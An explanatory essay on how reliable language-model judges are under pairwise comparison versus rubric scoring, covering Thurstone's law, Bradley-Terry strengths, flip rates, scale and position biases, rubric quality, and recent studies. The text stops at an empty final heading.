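# Pairwise Comparison and Rubric Scoring by Language Model Judges: How Reliable Each Is and What Follows

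## Two ways to ask a model for a judgment, and what "reliable" means

An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to assess the quality of text, usually text that another model wrote. AI judges rank chatbots on leaderboards, supply the reward signal used to train new models, and grade essays, legal memos and other work without an answer key. People can do all of this too, but they are slower and cost much more.

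A language model can judge text in two ways. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two candidate texts and names the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In absolute scoring, which many papers call "pointwise" scoring, the judge receives one text and scores it on a fixed scale, often using a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or levels.

In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) tested both formats on the same answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4o each answered 29 questions, ranging from coding to ethics. Two small OpenAI models then judged the answers. For every question, each judge answered "Which response is better?" 50 times, with the order shuffled, and separately scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

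The two models' answers received nearly equal average scores, 9.3 and 9.4. When the same judges compared the answers in pairs, they still picked winners, and on close to a third of the questions they gave the same verdict in all 50 runs. Their verdicts varied on other questions, and one judge's most common verdict on a reasoning question came up in fewer than half of the runs.

Yagubyan counts this against comparison, because a judge forced to choose will pick a winner even when the answers don't differ in quality. That may be right, but scores of 9.3 and 9.4 are near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to show a difference. A judge may well be able to tell two good answers apart side by side and still give each a 9. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody independently established which answers were better.

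### One text or two, overall or itemized

Asking a model for a judgment involves two separate choices. One is whether the judge receives one text or two, and the other is whether it gives a single overall verdict or works through listed criteria. Discussions of AI judges often confuse these choices by contrasting "comparison" with "rubrics". *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, from the American educators' association ASCD, calls scoring holistic when the scorer considers everything together and gives one overall judgment, and analytic when the scorer goes criterion by criterion. Either kind of scoring can be used with one text or two, so there are four combinations.

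| | Overall impression | Listed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One text | "Score this answer from 1 to 10." | "Give up to 4 points for accuracy, 3 for completeness and 3 for clarity, then add them up." |
| Two texts | "Which answer is better?" | "Which answer is more accurate? Which is more complete? Which is clearer? Which is better overall?" |

Yagubyan's experiment covers the left-hand column. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) is an example of judging one text with listed criteria. In that study, a language model graded law-school exams with a detailed rubric, and its grades correlated with the human grader's at up to 0.93.

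Pairwise comparison with a rubric is already common, so it deserves more attention than it gets. In *PublicAgent* (2025), which evaluates a system for analyzing public data, the judge compares two reports on four criteria, names a winner on each with an explanation, and then names an overall winner. *PsyScore* (2026) similarly uses GPT-5 and Gemini-3-pro to compare feedback on students' essays, with a win, tie or loss on each of several dimensions.

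*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a rubric helps a judge that is already comparing two answers, using small open models from the Qwen 3 family. The models judged answer pairs from RewardBench, a collection in which the better answer is labeled, and saw every pair in both orders. When the 4-billion-parameter model answered without step-by-step reasoning, a rubric raised its accuracy on safety questions from 84% to 95% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary chat slightly, from 95% to 93%. The paper's explanation is that safety judgments apply a policy, and the rubric spelled out that policy, including what counts as a proper refusal and when a refusal goes too far. That seems plausible, though the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse on safety with the rubric than without it.

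Many head-to-head tests set an overall comparison of two texts against an itemized score for one, so they change both the number of texts the judge sees and whether it uses a checklist. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that attorneys recovered the intended quality order of legal work far better by preference than by rubric, but this result can't show whether the second text or the missing checklist made the difference. The law-exam study reported in *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, came closer to separating the two. It found that comparing exam answers in pairs with the rubric did no better than scoring them one at a time with the rubric. The study covered only four exams, so this is only a hint that the criteria mattered more than the pairing there.

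Sometimes rubric scoring is the only option. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* notes that pairwise grading is of limited use when there is no second response to compare.

### From handwriting scales to chatbots

Both formats are much older than language models. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike built scales for the quality of handwriting and children's drawings, based on how often judges noticed a difference between two specimens. In 1927, Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago provided a theory for such scales.

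Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Show someone the same two handwriting specimens on two occasions, and they may prefer a different one each time. Thurstone's account was that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates from one look to the next around a most common value. Where the fluctuations of two specimens overlap, the worse one sometimes wins, and the frequency of those upsets reveals how close the two are. In symbols:

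S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. The term x₁₂ is the share of judgments in favor of specimen 1, converted into a distance on the normal curve. It is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.71 for 76%, and 1.28 for 90%. If the fluctuations are equal in size and uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂, where one unit is the size of the fluctuation. A specimen that wins 76% of its comparisons with another is therefore one unit above it on the scale.

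Later writers tend to credit comparative judgment with relying on people's consistency. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) states the assumption that people are consistent when they judge one thing against another and inconsistent when they judge a thing alone. But the 1927 law works only if judgments are somewhat inconsistent. If every judge picked the same specimen every time, x₁₂ would be infinite, and the comparisons would give the specimens' order but not the distances between them.

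Win rates can mislead as a measure of quality because they also depend on how ambiguous the items are. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* illustrates this with three specimens. B and C are equally good, and both are better than A, but B is easy to assess and C is ambiguous. B might beat A 90 or 95% of the time, while C might beat A only 70 or 80% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the win rates would put B well ahead of C. The same problem applies to win rates on a chatbot leaderboard.

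Examiners adopted the method decades later. Jones and Davies describe early studies in which senior examiners compared scripts from different exam papers to find out whether standards had changed over time or differed between exam boards. In 2004 Alastair Pollitt proposed replacing marking with comparison. No More Marking, a company that runs such assessments for schools, reports in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that it has assessed nearly 3 million pieces of writing this way since 2017 and has now added AI judges. By its own figures, AI judges agree with human judges about 80% of the time, compared with about 85% agreement among human judges.

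*Comparative Judgement*, from the English exam board AQA, cites a review in which the reliability of comparative judgment ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 would be total agreement between assessors. That is higher than examiners usually achieve with a mark scheme, but it is weaker evidence for comparison than it looks, because comparative judgment pools many judgments of every script by many examiners, and pooling raises reliability in any format. AQA lists this pooling as the method's biggest advantage. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays one at a time, without comparing them or using a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96, as predicted by the textbook formula for averaging k graders of reliability r, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

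Suskie (2015), in *An assessment beach read*, traces the rubric to Paul Diederich of the Educational Testing Service, who worked with two colleagues in 1961 to analyze readers' comments on thousands of student papers. According to Yang and colleagues, rubrics rest on the premise that quality can be divided into components, which a grader can score separately and then combine. This gives every grade a documented basis. But a rubric can omit qualities its author did not think of, and experienced readers often recognize qualities that they would struggle to list.

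AI judges in the current sense date from 2023. In Yagubyan's account of that year, Zheng and colleagues introduced "LLM-as-a-judge" and MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and showed that GPT-4's judgments correlated well with human preferences in aggregate, though an answer's position and length could sway them. Liu and colleagues' G-Eval added step-by-step reasoning, which brought the judgments closer to human ones. Zhu and colleagues trained a dedicated judge, JudgeLM. Neither the G-Eval nor the JudgeLM paper examined whether its judge would give the same verdict twice.

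Practice has since diverged. Anand (2026) writes in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that most of the field uses pairwise preference. In law, by contrast, Nagl finds that benchmarks and teaching tools have converged since 2025 on rubrics that experts write for each task and a language model applies.

### From verdicts to strengths

A pile of comparisons is not yet a scale. To make one, researchers now mostly use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a close relative of Thurstone's law. It gives each text i a strength s_i and derives from the strengths the chance that one text beats another:

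P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

Jones and Davies give an example with three pieces of student work. Student A's has a strength of 1.65 and Student B's a strength of −0.72. Since exp(1.65) is about 5.21 and exp(−0.72) about 0.49, the chance that a judge prefers A's work to B's is 5.21 / (5.21 + 0.49), or 0.91. Student C's work has a strength of 1.54, close to A's, so the chance that a judge prefers A's work to C's is only 0.53. In practice, software estimates the strengths from the judges' verdicts by searching for the values that make those verdicts most likely.

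The probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 10 to every strength changes none of them. A teacher can therefore use the strengths to tell how likely one essay is to beat another, but not whether either deserves to pass. To judge that, the teacher needs something from outside the comparisons, such as an essay that everyone agrees is on the borderline.

The number of possible pairs also grows quickly with the number of texts. A hundred texts make 4,950 pairs, though not all of them need judging. A common guideline is ten comparisons per text, or 1,000 for a hundred texts, while scoring each text once takes 100 judgments. Close comparisons improve the estimate more than lopsided ones. A comparison in which the favorite wins with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the estimate's precision, so comparing A with C adds about 0.25 and comparing A with B adds only about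 0.08.

### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is how consistent a judgment remains across changes that should not matter, such as rerunning the model, reordering the texts or rewording the prompt. Validity is how well a judgment reflects the quality the user wants to measure.

A judge can be reliable without being accurate. Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 60 of them. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdicts on every run, so it is perfectly reliable, but it is right on only 60 pairs. Now suppose a second judge has an 80% chance of picking the better answer on any pair, independently on each run. Its verdicts will differ between two runs on about 32 pairs in 100 (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so it is much less reliable than the first judge, although it is much more accurate. Repeated runs can also improve its accuracy. The majority verdict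 of 11 runs will be right on almost 99 pairs in 100, while 11 runs of the first judge will still be right on only 60.

Judges can be very repeatable and still disagree with one another. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored model answers for signs of misalignment, and 94% of its scores were identical across three runs. Yet its ranking of the answers correlated only moderately with a second judge's, at 0.60. When two judges contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the first judge's repeatability doesn't show which.

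Absolute scores can also be wrong when the ranking is right. Nagl observes that a judge can correlate perfectly with human graders and still give every answer three points too many. If three exam scripts deserve 2, 6 and 10 points and the judge gives them 5, 9 and 13, it ranks them correctly, but with a pass mark of 4 the first student passes an exam that they should have failed. Nagl also describes a larger error in a Polish study of an exam for a public-procurement appeals board. The judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them between 8 and 37 and failed them all.

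Measuring validity requires an outside standard, which is often hard to find. Yang and colleagues argue that each format is itself a definition of quality, so neither can be used to validate the other. Researchers can use tasks with verifiable answers, or produce texts that are better or worse by design and check whether the judge ranks them correctly. Many settle for measuring agreement between raters, but raters who agree may all be responding to the same surface feature.

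### The measures

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change, either when the judge repeats the comparison or when the two texts swap places. Yagubyan's version is the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. If the judge picks one answer in 43 of 50 runs and the other in 7, the flip rate is 14%. The average over all questions and both judges was 13.6%. Because the order varied from run to run, this figure mixes the effects of repetition and order. It also understates how often two single runs would disagree. If the flip rate on a question is 20%, two runs disagree 32% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the noisy judge above.

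Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions, or 76%. They would have agreed on about half the questions by chance, so kappa is only 0.51.

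A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items and ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's version is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite order. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models discover hypotheses, ranked models both by comparison and by rubric. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 depending on the subject area. Leaving ties aside, the two formats put about 76% of pairs in the same order in the area with the least agreement and 91% in the area with the most.

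The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between texts rather than from noise between runs or raters. For Yagubyan's judges, it was 0.58 and 0.77 across repeated runs.

These last figures cannot be compared directly with the flip rate, because the two measures have different values at chance. A judge that tossed a coin between two answers would be about 50% stable, while a judge that gave random scores would have an intraclass correlation of about 0. The 86% stability of comparisons therefore does not show that they are more reliable than scores.

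A flip rate depends on how close the two texts in each pair are, whereas an intraclass correlation depends on how widely the whole collection of texts varies. In Yagubyan's data, the noise in a single score had a variance of about 0.36 and the differences between questions had a variance of about 0.44, so the texts accounted for 55% of the total. If a judge with the same noise scored a collection that ran from dreadful to excellent, with a variance of 4, the texts would account for 92%. Anand finds that reliability also depends on the choice of judges. In that analysis, reliability is the share of variation that comes from differences between the models under test. Its upper limit for a single judge on MT-Bench questions is 0.60 when the analysis includes all nine judges and 0.80 when it includes only the six current ones.

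A fairer test converts the scores into verdicts and counts how often the verdicts flip. Suppose two answers truly differ by 0.2 points, about the average gap for one of Yagubyan's judges, and each score has the typical noise of 0.6 points. If each answer is scored once, the worse one scores higher about 41% of the time, assuming normal noise and ignoring ties. That is well above the flip rate of 13.6%, but the comparison is rough because the real gaps varied from question to question. A judge that consistently prefers one answer may also be consistently wrong.

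## How a rubric score is produced and where it varies

Producing a rubric score takes four steps. Someone writes the criteria, someone chooses a scale, the judge assesses the text, and a program extracts the points and adds them up. A choice at any step can change the score for the same text.

### From criteria to a total

A rubric for the question "Why do leaves change color in autumn?" might give 2 points for saying that chlorophyll breaks down, 2 for saying that other pigments then become visible, and 1 for naming shorter days as the trigger. It might also subtract 1 point for claiming that frost causes the colors. An answer that includes the breakdown of chlorophyll and the shorter days, but also includes the frost claim, gets 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 points out of 5.

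*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that draw on several kinds of thinking at once, uses rubrics made up of criteria like these. Each criterion should be clear and measurable, test one thing, and not depend on the others. Some are negative, like the one about frost. A holistic rubric instead describes, say, five or six levels of quality, and the judge picks the one that fits best.

### Two ways to read a score

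A language model writes by giving every possible next word or number a probability and then picking one. When it writes a score from 1 to 5, it gives each of the five scores a probability. A program can use the score the model picks, which is usually the most probable one, or it can average the five scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, illustrate the difference with two short stories. The judge prints a 5 for both, but the averages are 3.84 and 3.31. The probabilities below are invented to match those averages.

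| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Printed score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 6% | 14% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 5 | 3.84 |
| Story B | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 35% | 5 | 3.31 |

For story A, the weighted average is 1 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.14 + 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.40 = 3.84. The two stories have the same printed score, but story B has a lower average.

Wang and colleagues tested both readings with four judges on pairs of answers for which people had already marked the better one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, some of which had the judge look at both answers at once. Most of the gain came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on a 9-point scale, without reasoning first, it printed the same score for both answers in 17% of the RewardBench pairs. The average favored the better answer in 72% of those ties. Since a tie counts as half right,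 breaking them adds almost 4 percentage points (0.17 × 0.22), and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. Using a 99-point scale instead did not reduce ties, which GPT-4o still printed on 20% of the pairs.

Reasoning before scoring makes the average less useful, because afterwards nearly all the probability sits on one score. In the same test, reasoning cut the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from 10% of the scale to 4%. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of the averages was 79% without reasoning and 73% with it. All four judges are now old, and it is unclear how far these results apply to current models, which are trained to reason. Some providers hide the probabilities, but a developer can still approximate the average by scoring the same text several times with some randomness.

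The same idea works for yes/no criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that reads one criterion at a time. The program compares the probabilities the judge gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, so the judge never writes out a verdict. If the probabilities are 60% and 20%, the criterion counts as 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 met. The program uses these fractions in the total instead of whole points.

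### Scores that bunch together

Judges tend to use only a few of the available scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions and then grade its own answers from 0 to 5. It gave 79% of them a 5. Many of the questions had checkable answers that the model got right, so many of the 5s were deserved. But the scores can't be used to pick the best answer among those that got a 5.

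Kim and colleagues then changed only the scale. On their most unusual scale, which ran from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge's most common score was 7.0, given 58% of the time, presumably because it is a round number. Converted to a 100-point scale, 7.0 becomes 80, while the most common score on the 0–5 scale becomes 100.

Nobody would choose that scale in practice, but more ordinary changes also affect scores. When the scale ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 5, 20% of the scores on a test of instruction following moved by more than 10 points out of 100. Some of this movement may be noise that would also appear in a rerun on the same scale. Across twelve alternative scales, an average of 12% of scores moved that far on tasks with checkable answers and 20% on tasks that needed more judgment.

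Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of mathematics scores that moved by more than 10 points from 65% to 3% on the 6.2–7.2 scale. For open-ended chat questions, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. A fully correct proof is much easier to recognize than a perfect piece of advice. Kim and colleagues tested plain numerical scoring, so rubrics that describe every level may be less sensitive to the scale.

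No single scale is best for every judge and dataset. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each scale agreed best with human ratings in at least one combination.

Judges differ in where their scores cluster. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used most of a 10-point scale, while the largest Qwen judge scored nearly everything close to 10. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale and gave mostly middle scores. A pass mark of 7 that works for one judge could therefore pass almost everything with another.

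### Noise between runs

Yes/no criteria can be steadier than the noisy 10-point scores in Yagubyan's experiment. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev, a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion, judged a set of chemistry answers five times. Only about 3% of its verdicts changed between passes, and all of those had average probabilities between 40% and 60%. Luna, a language model, was less steady in a small check on rubrics with several levels, where it repeated its first judgment in 71 of 82 cases.

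Averaging several runs reduces this kind of noise. Averaging several judges removes less error than it would if their errors were independent, because judges make many of the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 between the errors of six small judges. If k judges have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them leaves (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k of the error variance. For six judges with a correlation of 0.78, that is 82%, compared with 17% for independent errors.

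*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that rerunning a prompt can't show how much the scores depend on the wording of the instruction, because every run uses the same wording. Anyone who deploys a judge commits to one wording. Both points also apply to the layout of the rubric.

### The order of the options and the criteria

A judge that sees only one text can't favor whichever text comes first. But a rubric that describes each score works like a multiple-choice question, and the judge can favor a score because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open models and 2,816 items, including chatbot answers, stories and news summaries.

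Each judge saw the same five-point rubric in ten different orders, arranged so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, picking the first option 28% of the time and the last 17%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral.

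Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias by only 8%. Adding worked examples of a very low and a very high score was the most effective change to the prompt and reduced the bias by a third. Most judges showed the least bias with three or five options and more with two or nine.

Shuffling the options and averaging the scores cancels the judge's preference for a position, but it doesn't always bring the scores closer to human ratings. Xu and colleagues compared ten shuffled gradings with ten gradings in the standard order. Shuffling improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for judges with a strong bias, and never clearly made it worse. The largest gain was 0.08. Random orders did about as well as balanced orders.

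Grading in three different orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%, so a few orders are enough. Grading ten times in the standard order gave only 8%, because the judges ran with randomness switched off and mostly gave the same scores each time.

The order of the criteria matters too when a judge scores several in one prompt. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between the best and worst positions was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 5-point scale, and at most 0.8. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, gave stories half a point more for engagement when that criterion came first. A developer can shuffle the criteria as well, or ask about each one in a separate prompt.

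These shifts can change which answer scores highest. With four candidate answers per question, switching from the standard order to an average over shuffled orders changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of questions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the ordering, but I think position bias explains only part of it. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no position bias, yet its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of questions. Whole-number scores often tie and averaging breaks those ties, so some of the changes are probably between answers that scored about the same.

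### Criteria that miss what matters

Shuffling does not help if the criteria are wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 rubrics that experts had written for two benchmarks of practical work. Ten of them gave more weight to requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential.

Rubrics that models write are often worse than those people write. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best automatic method recovered only 54% of the criteria that human experts had listed, even though it started from broad criteria that people had chosen. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The survey concludes that using a bad enough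 rubric is worse than using none.

Even good rubrics omit some merits. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues this about creative writing, where a piece may succeed in a way nobody anticipated.

Penalties cause a different problem, because they can cancel gains. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives 2 points for each issue the memo identifies and subtracts 4 for an overstated conclusion. A memo that identifies three issues but overstates its conclusion gets 2 points, the same as a memo that identifies one issue and makes no mistakes. Most lawyers would not consider the two equally useful, but the total doesn't show how they differ.

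### The answer key does most of the work

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tests how much the choice of judge matters when the rubric is good. Lin kept the rubrics fixed and varied the judge, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet with the official answers where these existed. The same six combinations of model and effort level then each graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 grades.

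Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and those between the judges explained 0.2%. These figures use the average of three gradings, which hides some noise, but single gradings were also very consistent (intraclass correlation 0.92). More expensive judges gave much the same scores. The blank sheet got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

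Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Removing the criteria and levels but keeping any official answer gave an intraclass correlation of 0.89, about the same as with the full rubric. Removing the official answers too lowered it to 0.63 and raised the scores. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but they mostly lost that ability on questions where they needed the official answer.

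Lin's title slightly misstates the result. These judges needed the answer key, and the detailed criteria added little. That makes the finding much less reassuring for work that has no official answer. The judges' scores for the six models' essays differed by at most 4% of full marks, whatever guidance the judges had. The essays may have been that similar, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Lin had no human markers, so the experiment can't show which.

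### Where a rubric does not rescue the judge

RAND tested five ways of using a rubric and compared the resulting scores with expert grades. The judges scored student essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and chatbot responses to harmful requests. The table shows the errors of GPT-4.1, the strongest judge on most of these tasks. An error of 0.10 means its scores were off by an average of 10% of the scale. A dash means RAND did not test the combination.

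| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| One item per prompt | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Rubric split into weighted subcriteria | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| Prompt tuned on synthetic examples | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The simplest method was best or nearly best on every task. RAND suspects that the subcriteria and the tuned prompts fitted the synthetic examples too closely and then failed on real ones. Weaker judges sometimes benefited from more structure. On the biology answers, for example, grading one item at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155.

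The 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in errors that RAND's headline result credits to the single-prompt method reflects better models, because the baseline judges were weaker models that used the same method. The relevant comparison between methods is within the table, which also shows that no method helped much on the essays. Even with the best method, GPT-4.1 was off by more than half a point on a six-point scale.

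Judges' scores can differ from an expert's even in mathematics, where a judge can check each step against a reference solution. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 224 solutions by high-school students to 14 exam problems, most of which were apparently worth well over ten points. The judges received the reference solution and a rubric with points for each step. They matched the expert's score on only 26% to 38% of the solutions, and were off by two points or more on 26% to 49%. When a second person graded 50 of the solutions, the two people matched on 82% and never differed by as much as two points.

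The judges did better on AI-written solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert on 68% of those, compared with 38% of the students' solutions. This helps explain why Lin's results look so much better, since Lin's judges graded answers by other models. Lin also measured the judges' agreement with one another, not with an examiner.

In one of the worst cases, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x, which equals sin 2x, with 2 sin 2x and carried on with the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. The judge, Gemini, pointed out the error but gave 11, because it credited the later steps for following logically from the wrong function. In another case, a student reached the correct area of a triangle without showing the algebra. Gemini treated the algebra as done and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14.

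Mao and colleagues tried to fix this with better prompts. Asking the judge to verify its work raised the share of large errors from 29% to 35%, and showing it two graded solutions to the same problem also failed to close the gap. Rewriting the students' solutions in a tidier style left 89% of the large errors in place. Another prompt told the judge to follow the student's reasoning further before scoring, which seems likely to encourage the leniency that caused the trouble. None of these prompts stated how many points to deduct for an early mistake that spoils the later steps, and a rubric that did might work better.

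### Which scores are stable enough to use

A single score is most reliable for short answers that the judge can check against an official answer key. Single scores on yes/no criteria are also fairly reliable when the judge's probability of "yes" is far from 50%, and a person can review the borderline cases.

For open-ended work, average scores over many texts are more useful than individual scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times each. The uncertainty in the averages was small compared with the difference between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking. These averages can sort models into broad tiers but can't reliably show which of two neighbors is better.

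Rankings also tend to be more stable than the scores themselves. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the GPT-OSS judges graded each solution 64 times with each of three prompts. The average scores differed between prompts, but the rankings correlated at more than 0.9. Averages like these are good enough for picking the best few of a hundred solutions. Before setting a pass mark, someone has to compare the judge's scores with those of human examiners on similar work.

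## How a pairwise verdict is produced and whether it repeats

A judge that compares two answers needs no scale, so its verdicts can't bunch near the top of one as scores do. The answers are usually labeled A and B, and the prompt can force a choice between them, allow a tie, or ask how strong the preference is.

### How a slight preference becomes a winner

Just before the judge writes its verdict, it gives each label a probability. Suppose two answers are almost equally good, and the judge gives "A" 52% and "B" 48%. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable label, so A wins every time. At temperature 1 it picks labels in proportion to their probabilities, so A wins about 52% of the time. The judge's preference is equally slight in both cases, so a verdict that never changes at temperature 0 is not evidence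 that one answer is clearly better.

A confident explanation is not strong evidence that the judge gave its verdict a high probability. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a judge compares two blog posts about Hawaii. In its explanation, the judge describes the second post as much better and the first as disjointed, but it gives the second a probability of only 64%, with 24% for the first and 13% for a tie.

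When a judge cannot declare a tie, even the smallest difference produces a winner. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reads judges' preferences directly from their probabilities and found exact ties in only 0.15% of judgments. Even if two texts are equally good, some accident of wording or order will make one probability higher than the other.

Asking for a graded preference keeps information that a forced choice discards. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared ways of measuring GPT-5's confidence in its verdicts. When GPT-5 was asked for the probability that response A was better, its stated probabilities differed from the actual share of correct verdicts by an average of 12 percentage points. The probabilities it assigned to its output tokens differed by 27 points.

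A tie option also helps, but ties are ambiguous. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) argues that a judge's tie is correct when people also find neither answer better, but loses information when people agree that one is better. People use ties mostly for close calls. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11% across pairs of models and 21% among closely matched models.

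The prompt in the repeated-trial study allowed "A, B, or tie", although Yagubyan describes the comparisons as forced choices. A tie was the most common verdict on 3 of the 29 questions for GPT-4.1-mini and on none for GPT-4o-mini, so both judges usually picked a winner.

### Fifty verdicts on the same two answers

In Yagubyan's main experiment, run at a temperature of 1, the flip rate on repetition averaged 13.6%, but few questions were near that average. The median flip rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, while each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 questions (28%).

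The two judges were often unstable on different questions. On one math question, GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times, while GPT-4o-mini gave its most common verdict only 27 times. On the two ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, but GPT-4.1-mini had an average flip rate of 27%. A developer therefore can't use one judge's repeatability to predict which questions another judge will be unstable on.

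The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question. The judge called a tie in 22 of 50 runs and split the other 28 between the two answers. The flip rate can exceed 50% because there are three possible verdicts, and it can reach about 67% when each comes up a third of the time.

The average gap between the scores for the two answers to a question was 0.19 points on a 10-point scale with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan tested whether one model's answers scored higher than the other's over all 29 questions and found no significant difference. Yagubyan takes this as a sign that pairwise comparisons exaggerate the differences between answers. But the test would also show no significant difference if each model clearly won half the questions.

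A single score had noise of about 0.6 points, so with 50 scores per answer, noise alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.1 points between answers. The actual gaps were two to four times as large, so the scores probably did reflect real differences on some questions, although a single score would usually be too noisy to show them.

Yagubyan also ran the comparisons ten times at temperature 0. The flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how the provider runs the model. Answer order may be another cause, because the main experiment shuffled the answers between runs, and this one presumably did too. One question still had a flip rate of 50%. A judge that always chose the first answer would have about that rate if the order were shuffled, and a rate of 0% if it were fixed.

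Rewording the prompt changed a judge's most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be noise, since each verdict came from only 20 runs.

Both judges are small, older models from one company, and Yagubyan chose closely matched answers. The 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would change its verdict on an ordinary pair.

### What voting fixes

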